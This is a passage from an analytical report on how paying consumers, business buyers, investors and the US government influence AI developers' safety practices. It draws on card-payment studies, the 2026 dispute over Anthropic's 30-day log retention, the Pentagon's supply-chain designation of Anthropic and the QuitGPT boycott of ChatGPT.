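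These are answers to a hypothetical offer, and people might behave differently if the offer were real. The estimate also counts only the benefit to users. If a chatbot helps a user defraud somebody, the $172 billion includes the user's valuation but not the victim's loss.

### Who pays, and for how long

The most detailed evidence on purchases comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which uses anonymised card records of 114 billion transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. The records identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For their main results, the researchers kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the records probably included the person's main card. That left 82 million consumers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*).

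In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four companies' services, with 2.4 percent paying OpenAI and 0.5 percent paying Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid spent $30 a month or less. People with incomes above $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people with incomes below $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as older people.

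Other payment records give similar figures. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that PNC Bank found about 2 percent of American households paid for AI, and Bank of America found about 3 percent. *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an analysis of data from the firm YipitData that puts the share of consumers paying for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude at 4.5 percent. Since about half of American adults use chatbots, these estimates imply that fewer than one user in ten pays.

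People who pay for AI often stop paying. The table shows the share of new subscribers still paying after a given time. The figures, most of them approximate, come from two reports on the study, Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026) and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
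| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Google | – | – | – | 20% to 25% |

Google's figure is a range because 凤凰网 gives 25 percent, while the study's abstract puts the lowest of the four companies at 20 percent. In the same data, Netflix and Spotify each kept about 70 percent of their subscribers for a year.

The records omit free users, accounts that employers pay for, and possibly subscriptions bought through Apple's and Google's app stores. Someone who moved a ChatGPT subscription from a card to an app store could therefore look like a lost customer. Two of the researchers sit on an advisory council of Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, and one is also a paid consultant to the company. He states that Fiserv did not direct the work.

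### Better models and lower prices

More customers switch when a better product appears. 凤凰网 reports that switching rose about 25 percent above its usual rate in the month that OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, and was still 23 percent above that rate the next month. If 4 in every 1,000 customers normally switched each month, about 5 would do so in the month of a release.

Egan and colleagues built a statistical model of demand to find out why some people pay for two AI services. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may simply be keen on AI, or may find that each service makes the other more useful. The researchers separated these explanations by following the same people over time. They found that people differ a lot in how much they like AI, but much less in which company they prefer. The correlation between people's tastes for OpenAI and Anthropic was 0.89, where 1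 would mean the two always went together. Having one service also made a second less valuable, and this effect had grown as the models became more alike.

Customers with such weak loyalty are sensitive to price. The model implies that a 10 percent price increase would reduce demand by 46 percent. Awan and colleagues found a milder reaction when they asked 69 paying ChatGPT users about a 25 percent increase. About 44 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would move to a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 15 percent would stop using AI tools.

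This sensitivity makes it harder for a company to charge for safety that customers cannot see. Suppose one developer raises its price from $20 to $21 to pay for better testing, while its rivals do not. It would lose about 23 percent of its paying customers over the 5 percent increase, by the model's estimate. If customers valued the testing at a dollar or more and believed the company's claims about it, they would have no reason to leave. A rule that made every developer test would also remove most of the problem, because no rival could undercut the careful company by skipping the tests.

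Competition looks different in studies of app downloads. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, which the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business summarises, examined seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches coincided with growth in the whole category, with little sign that one app took users from another. Both findings can be right, because a person can download a second app for free and keep the first, while a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

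Free use also explains why estimates of how many people use several AI products vary so much. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, only 17.6 percent of the 170 people who gave complete answers used a single platform, and the average was 2.8. Most of the survey's 388 responses came from people Awan and colleagues reached through Reddit and professional networks, so keen users were probably overrepresented. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average of 2.6 products in a sample chosen to resemble American adults by age, gender and ethnicity. Paying for several is rarer. In the YipitData analysis, only 13 percent of paying customers ever added a second AI product.

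### Did customers react to the events of early 2026?

In early 2026 Anthropic publicly refused to let the Trump administration use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the boycott of ChatGPT grew at about the same time. Card data show that payments to Anthropic rose sharply. Its share tripled between January and April in the records that Egan and colleagues used, according to Faisal.

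Indagari, which analyses the card payments of about 28 million Americans, found slower growth. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that Claude's paying customers increased by roughly 75 percent from January to mid-May. An earlier report on Indagari's data, EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026), says that subscriptions had already more than doubled in early 2026. The two reports may use different starting points or count customers differently, but every estimate shows rapid growth.

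The cause is much less clear. Sign-ups jumped in March after Anthropic's refusal, the best sign in these data that its conduct attracted customers. But the steepest growth came earlier, from late January through February, and EMARKETER attributes it to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. Anthropic had also released Claude 4.6, and growth continued after the jump in March. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* (2026) reports that former customers returned in record numbers in February. They could have come back for the new model, the company's stance or both.

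The data also limit how many customers OpenAI can have lost to Anthropic. If Anthropic's share tripled to 0.5 percent of consumers, it gained about a third of a percentage point, while OpenAI had 2.4 percent in April. Even if all of Anthropic's net gain came from OpenAI, OpenAI would have lost about an eighth of the customers it would otherwise have had. The true share is probably much lower, since many of Anthropic's new customers may never have paid OpenAI or may have kept both subscriptions.

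Card records show when customers stopped paying but not why. Researchers could look for evidence of the motive by comparing areas with different politics, as Gillingham and colleagues did for Tesla. If ChatGPT cancellations had risen much more in Democratic counties during the dispute than after earlier model releases, politics would be the more likely explanation.

### What easy switching means for a boycott

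Easy switching helps an organiser in one respect. Customers who leave ChatGPT can still use other AI, so they lose little by punishing OpenAI. More than half of OpenAI's new subscribers already stop paying within a year. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 percent of the company's revenue at the start of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, so it has reason to worry about losing subscribers.

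Customers who can easily switch products to join a boycott can also switch to get a better model, and they may return to the boycotted company if it releases one. A developer that delays a release to finish its safety tests risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Companies can see that customers switch when new models are released, but they have much weaker evidence that customers switch over safety.

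A boycott is also harder to notice when many subscribers cancel anyway. Of a million new ChatGPT subscribers, about 230,000 will have stopped paying a month later without any campaign. If another 20,000 left over safety, OpenAI would have difficulty telling this from an ordinary bad month unless they said why they were leaving.

A boycotter who would soon have left anyway also costs the company less. PNC found that the average AI subscription lasts seven months. For Cedar, the invented company with 10 million subscribers, an early release stopped being worthwhile once 5.2 percent of subscribers left for a year. If those subscribers would otherwise have stayed only seven more months, the threshold rises to 8.9 percent.

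High churn gives customers another way to hurt a company, though. Suppose Cedar loses 55 percent of its subscribers every year. It then has to attract 5.5 million new ones to stay the same size, and if a campaign put off a tenth of them, it would gain 550,000 fewer subscribers a year. Germans reacted to Tesla in a similar way. Fewer people bought its new cars, but owners were no more likely to sell their old ones. A campaign aimed at people choosing their first chatbot might therefore achieve more than one aimed only at current subscribers.

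Most users pay nothing, so they have no payment to withdraw. When a free user leaves, the company loses advertising views and conversations it might have used for training, but it may save more than that by no longer serving the user. Moving to a rival's paid plan has a clearer effect, but the user must be willing to start paying.

### Why concern and purchases differ

ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in 2026 while public opinion of AI was worsening. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a personal data marketplace that sells data for training AI, sees a contradiction. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes him as saying of people who call themselves opponents of AI that "they're using it". His business gives him an interest in playing down such opposition.

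Someone can sensibly vote for a law regulating AI and keep their subscription, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit without being the only one to slow down. The law would bind every developer, whereas one person's cancellation changes almost nothing and leaves that person without a useful tool. So the 76 percent who want more regulation should not be counted as potential boycotters.

Concern about AI also competes with other priorities. In Navigator's October survey, 21 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. Customers who care about safety may not know which company to choose, since they cannot judge safety by using the product.

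The people most worried about AI are often not customers. Navigator found that 58 percent of people who rarely or never use AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26 percent of frequent users. Young adults are a partial exception. Gallup found that their trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen sharply, and Egan and colleagues found that people under 55 were more likely to pay. An organiser looking for people with a subscription to cancel would do well to start with young adults.

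People also keep paying for subscriptions they no longer want, so continued payment doesn't prove approval. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2024) studied ten subscription services and found that cancellations jumped when a customer's payment card was replaced, which forced the customer to decide whether to renew. Many had evidently been paying for something they didn't want. If AI subscribers are similar, a campaign could raise cancellations just by reminding people of the charge, even among those with no opinion on the company's safety record.

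## Business and government customers

Consumers now provide less than half of the revenue of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and businesses provide most of the rest. A buyer that spends millions can negotiate terms with a developer, while a subscriber can only accept the standard terms or leave.

### Where the revenue comes from

In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business customers had overtaken consumers as its main source of revenue, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Friar had expected revenue from the two to be equal only at the end of the year. In July, business revenue grew by 32 percent and consumer revenue by 20 percent.

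Anthropic depends on businesses even more. About 80 percent of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to how much they use its models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). Each paid about $550 million, as much as 2.3 million people would pay in a year at $20 a month. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10 percent, but the five largest together still provided about a quarter of the revenue.

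Amazon and Google could put pressure on Anthropic without cancelling anything. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through their cloud services, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic concedes in the filing for its stock market listing that this could create conflicts of interest and make computing power harder to get.

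Many of Anthropic's business customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. By June 2026, customers had committed by contract to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion, Kahn reports, while Anthropic had committed to pay its suppliers at least $475 billion for computing. Cedar, the company in the earlier example, saved the cost of serving each subscriber who left. Anthropic would save much less if a large customer left, because it would still owe most of its computing bill. It could reduce the loss by selling the spare capacity or using it for research.

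### What investors' money changes

OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of just over $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Customers covered roughly half of its costs, and investors' money matters enough that a company in that position can survive a boycott if they keep paying, or could run short of money without losing any customers if they lose confidence.

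Anthropic's cash could replace the revenue from its five biggest customers for years, if its computing commitments did not use up the cash first. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Losing those customers would cost it about $4 billion a quarter, out of third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

Investors have little formal control over Anthropic. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors. The company's "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares. An investor who wanted Anthropic to take fewer precautions would have to persuade the founders or sell their shares.

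Anthropic faces financial pressure regardless of votes, though. It told investors in a filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its computing. Every delayed model makes that growth harder. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the company closely, thinks the filing understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### What a large buyer can demand

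A large buyer can negotiate how long the developer keeps its data, who may see it, and who pays if something goes wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps* (2026) reports that companies increasingly ask about deletion rights, auditability and the ability to move to another supplier. Many also require an independent security report before they buy. The most common is a SOC 2 report, for which an outside accountant checks the supplier's controls over customers' data. The check does not have to cover whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

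Governments can set conditions for thousands of purchases at once. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. It also told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The second instruction protects the public as well as the agency, but it covers only the agency's use of a model, so the developer can still sell the same model untested to everyone else.

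Insurers could in principle charge well-run AI companies less, as the nuclear utilities' mutual insurer did with well-run plants. So far, many have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Insurers have no financial reason to care about damage beyond that cap. They also set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to use.

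The clearest case of customers changing a developer's practice came in March 2023. Until then, OpenAI could improve its models with data that businesses sent through its programming interface. After collecting feedback from those customers for six months, it announced that it would no longer use their data this way unless they opted in, and that it would normally delete the data after 30 days. Such protections have since become standard in business contracts.

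In the same announcement, OpenAI also said it would no longer review these customers' applications before launch, because it had improved its automated monitoring. The business customers got more protection for their data and less scrutiny of what they built with the models. The public, which had no part in the discussion, had a stake only in the scrutiny.

### The dispute over 30-day logs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. The rule covers Fable and the more restricted Mythos models, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to AI寒武纪's *反噬来了，英伟达限制使用 Anthropic 模型*, it also overrode agreements with some paying businesses that Anthropic would keep nothing.

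Anthropic says it needs the logs to catch people who use its models to carry out cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or copy the models' abilities. One conversation is often not enough to identify them. Suppose a hacker divides an attack into ten tasks and submits each from a different account. Each task may look like ordinary programming, and the plan becomes visible only when someone compares all ten.

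Customers fear losing control of trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that by default they do not train on business customers' prompts or the models' answers, but both collect some data about how customers use the models. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had used some of this data to improve its models, according to 李 in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*. Customers worry that such data could reveal how their employees work even after a developer removes the names. Anthropic's safety reporting added to their alarm by describing a study that had scanned about 481 million interactions, which customers took as proof of how much the company could read.

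Their responses differed:

| Customer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Restricted its own staff's access in June while its lawyers reviewed the rule |
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable through its platform until Anthropic promises, irrevocably, to keep no data |
| Nvidia | Kept Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own models to monitor its supply chain |
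| Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor | Barred staff from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software |
| A large American utility | Dropped a plan to test Fable on core power infrastructure, but kept Anthropic's products in finance and personnel |

PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) reports that the drug maker Novo Nordisk also limits its use of Anthropic's models, letting staff use Claude with public material but not with proprietary data.

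In September, Anthropic compromised by letting eligible businesses apply to store the logs on their own servers, though it may withdraw the option. The timing suggests that the customers' resistance at least partly worked. The rule may still serve much of its purpose, since a criminal with a stolen account is unlikely to apply. But the reason for keeping the logs was to compare one customer's activity with another's, and the compromise could make that harder.

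The customers' worry is reasonable, because logs can leak and an employee of the developer might read them. But the people the logs are meant to protect, such as the victims of a cyberattack, are mostly not Anthropic's customers and had nobody negotiating for them. Palantir obtained access to OpenAI's Astra model on terms under which OpenAI keeps no data. In the example of Alder and Birch, caution became profitable when customers moved their business to the careful company, but here a customer rewarded the company that kept less evidence of misuse. OpenAI may have other ways to detect attacks, so this does not prove that its model is less safe, but it does show Anthropic that a precaution can lose it business.

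Some of the critics were also selling alternatives. Microsoft competes for the same business customers, and 李 reports that it had offered at least one large OpenAI customer an AI system that would run entirely on private servers. Nvidia's alternative was its own family of models.

Mowshowitz lists the data rule, unpopular models and stronger competition among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter. Nobody has separated their effects. That is still fast growth for three months, but Anthropic's rivals can see which of its policies customers disliked.

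### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The American military went much further than any business customer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, drawn from a court opinion:

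- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

In a public statement in February, Amodei accepted most military work, including foreign intelligence and partly autonomous weapons, but argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He was also concerned that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing that are harmless one at a time, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

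The department argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not Amodei. Government lawyers also said in March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it believed the military had broken one of the company's rules. Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of doing so.

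These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they are a weaker basis for the label, which also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms cannot order other companies to stop buying from it.

On 27 February, hours after the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It let the military use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with safeguards that the company described publicly:

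| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Use must follow existing privacy law; an amendment in March barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |

OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its technical safeguards, and keep staff with security clearances involved. Running the models only in the cloud makes it harder to build them into a weapon. OpenAI argued that these measures protected people better than a contract clause alone. The main weakness is the weapons clause, which forbids only what law or policy already restricts. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would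 not loosen it. But the company published only excerpts of the contract, so outsiders cannot check this.

Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment on surveillance came within days, after public criticism and cancellations by ChatGPT users. At least on paper, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI that was close to one it had refused from Anthropic.

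### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

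Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering a further challenge, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Unless a challenge succeeds, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. The court decided what one procurement law allows and did not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

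The commercial damage has been smaller than Anthropic feared. Its finance chief warned in a court declaration in March that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times as high as a year earlier, though nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the label. The risk remains, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists President Trump among the main hazards in the company's filing.

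Anthropic could afford to refuse because the military was a small customer. Even if the department had paid the whole $200 million in one year, it would have been about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. A developer that relied on the government for half its sales could hardly have refused. Having many customers therefore makes it easier for a company to keep a safety rule when one of them objects, but also to ignore a boycott.

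### When a large buyer's interests match the public's

Large buyers have gotten results that individual customers have not. Businesses got OpenAI to stop training on their data and Anthropic to offer a way around its logging rule, and the military replaced a supplier within days. Each buyer was pursuing its own interests, so the public benefited only when it shared them.

Business and government customers, like individual ones, have the most reason to demand safety when they would have to pay for the harm. A hospital that could be sued over a chatbot's bad advice has a strong reason to demand tests of medical accuracy, but a bank has little reason to accept monitoring that might stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a water company.

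A buyer that wanted to protect outsiders could still do so cheaply by refusing to renew its contract unless the developer published its outside auditor's findings. These would include the scope of the audit and any part of the model the auditor could not examine. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised the White House that they will appoint auditors, so publishing the findings would add little to their costs. If the five customers that provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue made the request together, the company would find it very hard to refuse.

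Employees, students and voters have some influence over what their institutions buy. A university that buys 50,000 accounts at $20 a month each spends $12 million a year, and its staff and students can ask what conditions it set. Persuading one purchasing committee could move as much money as persuading 50,000 people to cancel their own subscriptions, and the committee can put its demand in a contract.

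## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT until OpenAI changed its conduct. It tried to put pressure on OpenAI through individual subscriptions, as large buyers do through contracts. App-analytics firms measured a reaction among American users at the end of February, but much of the press coverage confused those measurements with the campaign's own counts of its supporters.

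### How the campaign began and what it wanted

According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists and digital organisers formed QuitGPT in response to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. The organisers told Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose information, that their first Instagram post got 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*).

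In February, QuitGPT's website added the complaint that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people, screened job applicants with a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It also criticised OpenAI's lobbying against state AI laws, its plans for advertising, its data centres and its retreat from its non-profit mission. But the site's only condition for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives commit to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's own political fund.

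The boycott's safety complaints were mainly about harm to users. Its website blamed ChatGPT for mental-health crises and emotional dependence and, according to Futurism, accused OpenAI's leaders of "lies, deception and recklessness". It did not ask for a safety test, an outside audit or a delayed release. The demand about donations was indirectly related to safety, because the industry's fund opposes politicians who want to regulate AI.

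On 27 February OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of Defense, hours after Anthropic lost that role for refusing the department's terms. Euronews (2026) reported that QuitGPT accused Sam Altman of "putting us all at risk of lethal AI" for profit. The organisers added a demand that OpenAI bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. This brought the campaign closer to AI safety, since both uses could harm people who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

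The campaign's supporters wanted different things, and OpenAI could not have satisfied all of them by changing one contract. About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Some were worried about surveillance, and others about data centres, billionaires or the treatment of Anthropic. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned the crowd that AI would kill everybody.

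### What the app data measured

The most quoted figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled on Saturday 28 February, rising 295 percent from the day before. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls, so readers cannot work out from the percentage what share of users left.

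IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* contrasted the 295 percent with an "average daily churn of 9 per cent". The 9 percent was the average day-to-day change in uninstalls over the previous month, not the share of users who left each day. An app that lost 9 percent of its users every day would lose half of them in just over a week, unless new ones replaced them.

The increase lasted longer than a day. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days, so those four days had about as many uninstalls as 12 ordinary days. But people who delete the app can keep using the website, and deleting it does not cancel a subscription.

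Downloads and usage changed less. ChatGPT's American downloads rose by 14 percent on the Friday and fell by 13 percent on the Saturday, which returned them to roughly Thursday's level. They fell by another 5 percent on Sunday. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13 percent on Saturday, but Lee puts it only 2 percent below the previous week. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent in a day, though reviews are a better sign of anger than of lost customers.

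Claude's American downloads rose immediately, by 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, more than doubling in two days. On Saturday, Claude also reached first place in Apple's American App Store. The analytics firm Appfigures found that Claude's daily American downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time that day, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. Sensor Tower dates this to 2 March, but both firms estimate downloads, so a two-day difference is unsurprising.

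Claude's mobile audience could have grown substantially even if only a small share of ChatGPT's users had switched, because ChatGPT's was 60 times as large. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60 percent.

### What the campaign counted

In February, TechRadar reported just over 17,000 pledges on the QuitGPT campaign's website from people who had cancelled or said they would. The campaign later claimed 700,000, a figure that Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) describes as pledges to cancel. By early March, the campaign claimed 2.5 million.

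These totals are not verified cancellations. Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app, or only shared news of the boycott on social media. One version of QuitGPT's site said that its supporters "have joined the boycott". Another said that they "have taken action", which a footnote defined as sharing on social media or joining on the site. The total could therefore include people who had never used ChatGPT, and might count someone who shared several posts more than once.

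Some news reports counted people who had pledged to boycott ChatGPT as having left it. *Millions of ChatGPT users are uninstalling app over controversial decision* (Harker, 2026) reported that over a million people had removed the app, citing a count from a boycott pledge site. According to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026), the campaign claimed four million by June, based on website signatures, social media shares and what it called "credible app usage data".

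The organisers told Psst.org that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, at a time when they claimed 4.5 million supporters. That is about one cancellation for every 22 supporters. Psst.org did not verify either figure, and the organisers did not explain how they arrived at the 200,000 estimate.

### What the cancellations could have cost

The number of cancellations is unknown, but a range of guesses can show how much money might have been involved. OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers at the end of February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Platformer reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue extended over a full year) was $25 billion.

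The estimate also needs some assumptions:

- Everyone who cancelled was paying $20 a month. Some plans cost less and others much more.
- Nobody who cancelled would have left during the period anyway.
- Nobody came back early, and nobody subscribed in order to support OpenAI.
- Revenue would otherwise have stayed at $25 billion a year.

| Assumed cancellations | Share of 50 million subscribers | Revenue lost in 3 months | Revenue lost in 12 months | 12-month loss as a share of revenue |
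|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1% | $3 million | $12 million | 0.05% |
| 200,000 (the organisers' estimate) | 0.4% | $12 million | $48 million | 0.2% |
| 500,000 | 1% | $30 million | $120 million | 0.5% |
| 2.5 million (if every supporter in early March had paid and cancelled) | 5% | $150 million | $600 million | 2.4% |

Even the figure in the last row, which is far too high to be realistic, is less than 3 percent of revenue. OpenAI would have lost even less in profit, because it would have saved the cost of serving those customers.

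OpenAI's growth would have hidden losses on this scale. Its annualised revenue had risen from $21.4 billion to $25 billion in the first two months of the year, an increase of about $60 million a day. At that pace the company would have replaced the $48 million in the organisers' estimate in less than a day, and the $600 million in ten days.

Suppose OpenAI's managers would have found it hard to ignore a loss of 5 percent of annual revenue, or $1.25 billion. At $20 a month, 5.2 million subscribers, about a tenth of the total, would have had to leave for a year to cause that loss. If they returned after three months, 21 million would have had to leave, or 42 percent. PNC Bank estimates that AI subscriptions last seven months on average. If the people who cancelled would otherwise have stayed for only seven more months, the boycott would have needed 8.9 million of them, or 18 percent.

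In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto reached a similar conclusion. If 10 million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. He puts this at 0.33 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue that OpenAI was aiming for in 2026, though $120 million a year is actually 0.4 percent. Either way, he is right to call the loss a rounding error.

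The organisers also say they reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. Nobody could have observed this, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The figure is about 31 times the $48 million a year that 200,000 subscribers would pay, so the organisers may have multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its sales. If so, the $1.5 billion is based on the same unverified estimate.

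### ChatGPT and Claude during the rest of 2026

OpenAI grew quickly by most measures after the boycott, but ChatGPT's market share fell. The last two rows of the table use data from the analytics firm Apptopia on daily users of the leading chatbot apps.

| | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 900 million | 1.2 billion (December) |
| Paying subscribers | Over 50 million, consumers only | Over 100 million, including business plans (December) |
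| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $25 billion | About $50 billion (end of November) |
| ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the US | 42% | 38.7% (March) |
| Claude's share | About 4% | About 17% (June report) |

The subscriber figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are individuals, so the number of paying consumers may have grown by much less than the table suggests. Revenue from businesses could also hide a loss among consumers.

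OpenAI's revenue later stalled. In November it was roughly where it had been two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The report she cites, which relies on anonymous sources, attributes the stall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, notes that revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, well after the boycott's peak. The February boycott is therefore unlikely to be the reason revenue stopped growing in October.

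ChatGPT's losses cannot account for all of Claude's rise. Claude's share of daily users rose by about 6 percentage points in March, to 10 percent, while ChatGPT's fell by just over 3 points, according to the April edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots*. Even if Claude had picked up everything that ChatGPT lost, nearly half of its gain would have come from elsewhere.

The June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* concludes that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. More than half of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in January, and that share later increased. But ChatGPT's daily users in the United States had fallen by 12 percent since the start of the year, so some Americans were leaving it or opening it less often.

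### A decline that had already begun

ChatGPT was losing market share well before the boycott. Its share of daily American app users fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, an average of 2.5 points a month, according to the March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). In March it fell about 3.3 points, so the boycott's visible effect on market share was less than one percentage point, if it had any.

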